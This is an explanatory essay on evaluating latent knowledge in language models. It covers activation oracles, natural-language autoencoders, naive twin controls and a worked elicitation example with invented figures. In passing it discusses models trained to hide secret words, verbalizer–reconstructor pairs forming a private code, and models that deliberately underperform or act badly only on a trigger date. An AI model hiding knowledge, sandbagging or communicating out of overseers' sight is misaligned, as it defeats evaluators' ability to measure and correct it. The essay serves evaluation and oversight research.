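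The autoencoders also worked on fine-tuned copies without retraining, which is useful. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for lightly fine-tuned copies of four models, with reconstruction noticeably worse only for the largest.

Some secrets are weaker tests. Cywiński and colleagues also trained a model to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard code for text, without revealing their content. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle identified 59% of these instructions. But the coded instruction is in the prompt, and the original model could already decode some Base64, so text inversion could account for part of that score.

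### What rebuilding an activation can show

An autoencoder's description has an advantage over an answer to a question because no questioner suggested its content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in their original language. If they had instead asked an activation oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, the idea in its answer could have come from the question.

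Autoencoders' descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a particular source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby positions were more reliable. The descriptions sometimes quoted the input word for word, which is partial text inversion.

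A good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can contain that information too. If the verbalizer names the wrong Korean king, the reconstructor may still produce an activation typical of Korean history, which will be close to the original.

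*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one autoencoder, using its reconstructor to judge how well descriptions matched an activation. The activation's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that isn't clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the difference between the two results is large.

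The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes this happening consistently in a 2026 synthetic experiment. It doesn't seem to be a serious problem in the autoencoders that Denamganaï and Fraser-Taliente's group examined, because paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstructions.

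The verbalizer's own knowledge remains a problem even when nobody asks a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in AI training. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, but its verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model and so had learned about the study too. The descriptions are good evidence that the model knew of the study, but weaker evidence that it was representing the study at that moment.

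### Comparing descriptions with the text

The text-only baseline depends heavily on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. They gave Qwen either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions in the text. With almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given the descriptions than when given the text.

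Qwen's activations may therefore contain conclusions that don't appear in its answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a more capable model could find the clues in the text. The verbalizer might have recovered some of the text from the activations and learned during training to draw conclusions from it. To test this, a researcher could train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text and see whether they help as much.

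Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to write questions that can't be answered from the text. They used a language model to split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the later part. The answers were meant to be hard to guess from the earlier part but plausible to read from the activations. This method is sensible, but it still needs a text-only baseline because the language model may misjudge what is hard to guess.

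They did make such a comparison for questions about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An earlier oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation. It averaged 2.10 when given the last 50, which was better than Qwen3 8B did with the full text. A tester who gave the oracle only one activation would have concluded that activations didn't help.

### Confident answers and blind spots

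It would help to know when a verbalizer is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret-word models. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle rated both a right answer and a wrong one at 100. When the researchers asked the same question 20 times, the right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%.

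Having the oracle score a list of 20 possible words worked even better and more than doubled the accuracy of one oracle. But the list also supplies the possible answers, so an oracle guessing at random would be right 5% of the time. If the secret word isn't on the list, the method will still choose one of the words that are.

Bauer and colleagues also used agreement to filter answers. An oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases where at least eight out of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but this discarded more than 80% of the cases. Agreement can reduce random errors, but it doesn't show where an answer came from, because a verbalizer that infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz may well do so every time.

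A verbalizer can also miss information that is present. In the clearest case in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), training an oracle on a secret-word model's activations made it worse at finding that model's word, though the researchers had expected it to improve. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

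Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Perhaps these oracles had learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout their training and rarely helped them answer a question. Whatever the reason, training a verbalizer specifically on a suspect model may make it worse at finding what that model is hiding.

### Controls for a verbalizer

Suppose a tester teaches a target shuffled facts about the favourite sports of 200 invented people. The verbalizer doesn't learn them. The tester then asks it about each person under four conditions:

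| What the verbalizer receives | Names the person's sport |
|---|---|
| Activations from the target that learned the facts | 40% |
| The text, without activations | 8% |
| Activations from the original model, which never learned the facts | 10% |
| Activations from the target reading another person's name | 9% |

The original model is the naive control because it lacks only the target's knowledge, while the text and the verbalizer stay the same. Correcting for its score gives (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), so the verbalizer recovered about a third of the facts from the target. The text-only run is still worth doing because it is easy and works even when the tester has no copy of the model from before it learned the facts.

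In the last row, the tester asks about one person but swaps in activations from another. If the verbalizer names the other person's sport about 40% of the time, its answers depend on the activations rather than the question. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check, swapping the activations while keeping the list of possible answers fixed. A swap can't rule out text inversion, because the verbalizer might recover the other person's name, so the tester also needs the model that never learned the facts.

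Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues' use of three secret words suggests an even better design. The tester can train two copies of the target, teaching one that Maria Silva's favourite sport is tennis and the other that it is football, and then give both the same text. If the verbalizer outputs "tennis" for both, its answers do not reflect what the copies learned. A probe trained on the same activations, and tested on people not included in its training, can help show whether the information could be read from them.

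## An elicitation plan with controls, worked through

Most evaluations draw out answers in more than one way, such as asking open questions, offering answer options, fine-tuning the model and reading its activations. Each method needs a control. Planning the controls together saves work, because one good naive control can serve for nearly all the methods.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim. "The model learned the facts in these documents" and "A beginner could get these facts out of the model" need different controls. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, asks evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.
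2. List the routes by which the right answer could reach the result without coming from the model. It helps to imagine someone who knows nothing about the subject but badly wants a high score. They would study the wording, the options, the questioner's reactions and whatever a search turned up.
3. Pick the naive controls. The best is a twin, meaning a model trained in the same way on the same text, except for the documents that contain the facts.
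4. Divide the facts at random. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final test. With 800 facts, that could be 5, 595 and 200.
5. Fix the analysis before testing, including the number of attempts, the marking rule, the formula and the results that would count against the claim. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, recommend registering such a plan in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Testers may still change the plan, but they have to record and justify each change.
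6. Run a small pilot on the exploratory items. If the control answers many of the open questions correctly, it isn't naive, and the tester needs another one.
7. Go from open questions to specific ones, starting a new conversation each time. Fine-tune last, and only on a copy of the model.
8. Mix the replies from the target and the control, and give them to a marker who doesn't know which model wrote which.
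9. Report every condition, including those that found nothing.

The plan also needs a rule for throwing out failed attempts, for instance when a tool crashes. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a group that tests AI models, warns that treating real failures as spurious may lead testers to overestimate a model's ability. The tester should apply the same rule to the control, or only the target's failures will be excused.

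Starting a new conversation stops earlier prompts from affecting the model, but the testers still remember them. A tester who has just watched the model choose "1931" from four options may word the next open question more helpfully, or accept "around 1930" as correct. Asking the open questions first prevents this.

### What each control can reveal

| Route | Control | What it means if the control fails |
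|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Plant a plausible wrong answer instead of the right one | If the model adopts wrong answers as readily as right ones, its right answers are not evidence of knowledge |
| Hints | Show a reader the hint and the options without the question | If the reader does better than with the options alone, the hint contains part of the answer |
| The questioner | Use an equally skilled questioner who doesn't know the answer | If the score drops, the informed questioner was supplying some of it |
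| Answer options | Show the options without the question | If the score is above chance, the options give something away, and chance is too low a baseline |
| Repeated attempts | Mark the attempts against the answer to a different question | If many still count as right, guessing explains much of the score |
| Search and other tools | Block known answer pages and read the logs | If the score drops, the model was finding answers that someone had already posted |
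| Choice of prompt, setting or layer | Test on facts that played no part in the choice | If the score drops, the tester had picked a lucky setup |
| Worked examples and fine-tuning | Give the naive control the same examples | If it improves as much as the target, the examples taught the task |
| Labelled probe | Train the same probe on the naive control's activations | If it does as well, it learned from its labels or from the text |
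| Probe without labels | Use questions on which truth and a competing feature disagree | If the probe follows the other feature, it isn't detecting truth |
| Verbalizer | Give it the naive control's activations | If it still names the facts, they are not coming from the target's knowledge |

A failed control doesn't show that the model is ignorant. If a reader can pick 90% of the right answers from the options alone, the model may still know every one of them, but this multiple-choice test can't show whether it does.

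### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has trained a model on a huge collection of text that included the archive of a small shipping company. The tester claims that the model learned facts from the archive, including some it doesn't state when asked plainly.

The archive provides 800 facts, such as which cargo a ship carried on a certain voyage, and none can be worked out from another. The tester sets aside 200 for the final test. The developer has trained a twin model on the same collection without the archive. Both models answer the 200 questions without options, and then with four options in new conversations. The tester then fine-tunes a copy of each model on the 595 tuning facts and asks the 200 open questions again.

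| Procedure | Target | Twin | Difference | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 22% | 2% | 20 points | 20% |
| Four options | 61% | 34% | 27 points | 41% |
| Open questions after fine-tuning | 48% | 5% | 43 points | 45% |

The last column uses the guessing correction, with the twin's score as the baseline. For the questions with options, it is

(0.61 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.41

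The twin's score of 34% is well above the 25% expected by chance, so the options probably contain clues to the correct answers. If the tester had used chance as the baseline, they would have calculated a corrected share of 48% and credited the target with about 14 more facts.

These are scores on a sample of facts, so the tester should give an interval. Both models answered the same questions, and the size of the interval depends on how often only one of them was right. Suppose that with four options, both models were right on 52 facts, only the target on 70, only the twin on 16, and neither on 62. The difference is (70 − 16)/200 = 0.27, and its standard error is

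√(70 + 16 − (70 − 16)²/200) / 200 = 8.45/200 = 0.042

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 19 to 35 points. A similar calculation for the corrected share gives roughly 30% to 52%.

The interval accounts for chance in which facts ended up in the test, but not for chance in training. A second twin with different random starting values might have scored 30% or 38%. The interval is also too narrow if the facts come in groups, such as 20 from each of ten ships' logs, because a model may have learned one log well and another hardly at all. Statistical methods called mixed models can account for such groups. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one such method often measures the uncertainty in language models' scores more precisely than current techniques, and illustrates it with results from 22 models.

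The tester can conclude that the target learned facts from the archive, because it answered 44 open questions correctly, the twin answered 4, and the archive is the only planned difference between them. The target also holds facts that it doesn't produce when asked plainly. Fine-tuning on other facts raised its score by 26 points and the twin's by only 3, so most of the target's gain can't have come from what the fine-tuning taught. The corrected shares suggest that the target held about 90 of the 200 facts and produced about 40 of them when asked plainly, which leaves about 50 as latent knowledge.

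The multiple-choice result supports this, since 41% and 45% are well within sampling error of each other. Multiple-choice options can give the answer away and fine-tuning can teach it, but these different weaknesses would be unlikely to produce such similar figures after the correction.

The tester can't conclude that the target knows 61% of the facts, or say which facts it knows. By the correction, about 40 of the 122 right answers it gave when shown options came from the options or from luck, but nothing distinguishes those 40 from the rest.

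If the twin had scored 44% after fine-tuning instead of 5%, the corrected share for that procedure would have been only 7%. Anyone who saw only the target's 48% would have been just as impressed, but the tester would have had to conclude that the target had learned the answers from the training, perhaps because the facts were not independent after all.

### When there is no twin

Training a twin can cost as much as training the target, and outside testers can rarely do it. Several substitutes exist, but each can bias the result.

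One control is to use facts from after the target's training data ends. If the data ends in March, the target can't have learned what happened in June, so its score on questions about June shows what the procedure supplies. But the later facts may be easier or harder to guess than the earlier ones. If a company has reported rising profits for ten years, a model can guess that it did so again. The baseline will be too high, and the target will seem to know less than it does. An older model that predates both sets of facts can help check this, because it should score about the same on each. The tester also has to be sure when the training data ends, since developers may add newer text late in training.

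Invented facts avoid the problem of dates, but the target may treat them differently from real ones. If the names sound odd, it may answer "I don't know" where it would have guessed about a real name, which makes the baseline too low. Training the target on a random half of the invented facts makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for facts it learned in its original training.

Shuffled facts pair real names with real but wrong answers, so nothing sounds odd. But a model that knows the true answer will avoid the shuffled one. Suppose the model knows half of the facts, guesses at random on the rest, and sees both the true and the shuffled answer among four options. It will pick the shuffled answer 12.5% of the time, whereas a model that knew nothing would pick it 25% of the time. If 12.5% is used as the baseline, the target's 62.5% on the real questions gives a corrected share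 of 57% instead of 50%. Leaving the true answer out of the shuffled questions prevents this error.

Developers can also use an earlier checkpoint as a control, meaning a copy of the target saved before it trained on the documents. The checkpoint resembles the target, but it is probably worse at following instructions and using hints, so its score may understate what the procedure supplies. To measure this difference, the tester can put invented facts in the prompt and compare how well each model uses them. There may also be no checkpoint from before the target trained on the facts, because the same facts often appear in many documents spread throughout training.

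A copy of the target that has been trained to unlearn the facts is usually a bad control. Fine-tuning would often bring the facts back in the control too, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had supplied them.

It is best to use two substitutes that are likely to err in opposite directions. Suppose the target scores 50%, later facts that are fairly easy to guess give a baseline of 20%, and a weak earlier checkpoint gives a baseline of 10%. The corrected share is 38% with the first baseline and 44% with the second, and the true figure probably lies between them.

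### Help that a real user could supply

People who study misuse may object that it doesn't matter where an answer came from, because dangerous instructions work just as well if a criminal had to add a hint to get them. They often test a model with a red team, a group that tries to get dangerous results from it. The red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model and has to do at least as well as they would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation.

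This is a good reason to count some kinds of help, but it only covers help that those people could get. So the tester should ask who could supply it:

| Help | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Web search, several attempts, asking for second thoughts | Almost anyone |
| A program that runs the model's code and reports errors | Anyone with some technical skill |
| Fine-tuning | Someone with the weights or a fine-tuning service, and suitable examples |
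| Knowing which of the model's ideas to pursue | A specialist |
| Four options that include the right answer, or a checker with the answer key | Only someone who already has the answer |

The AI Security Institute makes a similar point in its protocol. Malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they have, so a single score can't be right for all of them.

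Redwood Research suggests comparing the red team's labour and skill with those of the people it stands in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the likely lone terrorists and have more skill, though it wouldn't match the whole open-source community. Its extra skill and persistence make its result a cautious upper limit on what those people could get from the model. But a red team can also know the answer in advance, which no terrorist does. If its members steer the model towards that answer, the limit may be too high to be useful, as may have happened when Esvelt questioned a model about a risk he already knew.

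In the invented example, anyone could ask the open questions, so 22% is a fair measure of what an ordinary user would get. The 61% is irrelevant to misuse, because a user would already need to know the right answer to write the options. The 48% required fine-tuning on 595 facts from the archive, and someone who had those would probably have the whole archive and wouldn't need the model. But if part of the archive had leaked and anyone could download the model, a skilled user could fine-tune it on that part to recover some of the rest.

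For this purpose the tester should compare people who have the model with people who don't. The twin's score shouldn't be subtracted, since a user benefits from a right answer whether or not it came from the archive. Suppose that people who can search the web answer 25% of questions correctly, and that similar people with both web search and the model answer 40%. The model has added 15 points. If specialists go from 60% to 62%, it has added almost nothing for them, although their final score is higher.

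The report should therefore state the model's ability without help and with each realistic kind of help, and say who has access to each kind. Readers can then use the unaided figure to judge what a beginner could get from the model, and the other figures to judge what someone better equipped could get.

### When strict controls hide real ability

Subtracting the twin's score can also understate what the target knows, because the target may know many of the facts that its twin guessed. With a strict enough control, a tester could make a capable model look harmless.

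Reporting a lower and an upper figure avoids having to choose. The lower figure is the plain difference between the two scores, and the upper figure is the target's full score. These are 27% and 61% for the questions with options, and 43% and 48% after fine-tuning.

The two figures differ by the control's score, so we can narrow the range by looking for a procedure that brings out a lot from the target and very little from the control. In the example, fine-tuning on independent facts does this far better than multiple choice, and the choice of correction formula hardly matters.

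Neither figure allows for sampling error, which widens the range by several points at each end. The lower figure is also too high if the twin uses hints less well than the model. The upper figure may be too low, because all three procedures may have missed something the model knows. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release should start from the upper figure and keep in mind that the model may know more. Anyone claiming that the model has hidden knowledge should rely on the lower figure.

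### What evaluators' guidance asks for

When the AI Security Institute published its protocol in 2025, it was mainly worried about underestimating dangerous models. The institute tells researchers to set an appropriate baseline, run a pilot, keep test data out of training, and share negative results as well as positive ones. It also tells them to try every prompting technique that might improve a model's performance.

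The 2026 guide from the International Network gives more weight to the opposite error. It warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning that a prompt suits the test questions so well that the score overstates what the model can do. It describes tuning on the same data used for the final results as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in the field. It says evaluators should record the settings they tried and discarded, and it treats registering the plan in advance as best practice. It also warns that models may search for benchmark answers online.

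This is an improvement, but the guide doesn't recommend a control that lacks the knowledge. It does suggest comparing models with people or other AI systems, mainly to show whether a score is good or poor. Testing on fresh questions can't replace a control without the knowledge, because options that give away the answers will do so on fresh questions too. In the invented example, a tester could separate the tuning and test facts perfectly, record every setting and still report that the model knows 61% of the archive.

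The guide leaves the interpretation of results to others. It builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards institute, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft also covers analysis and reporting. The International Network also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if its cause is the one the tester claims. For claims about a model's knowledge, a naive control is one of the most direct ways to show this.

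Guidance on studies of how much AI helps people has developed separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts standards from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. In November 2026 the US institute asked for comments on its own draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies must now write instead of "AI", according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).) In a randomised trial of this kind, the control group differs from the treatment group in access to the model rather than in knowledge of the subject. The trial can therefore show that the model helped people without showing whether the model knew the answer or its users drew it out with good hints.

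Redwood Research comes closest to discussing the problem that a test can teach a model the ability being tested. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could behave badly only when it sees the date 2024. If they train it on exactly that task, it may learn the trick during training, as even the very old GPT-2 probably could. If they train it on less similar tasks, a model that deliberately underperforms might do so only on the test. A naive twin would make this problem easier to manage. The testers could train both models on closely related tasks, which makes it harder for the target to hide an ability, and use the twin's improvement to estimate how much the training taught.
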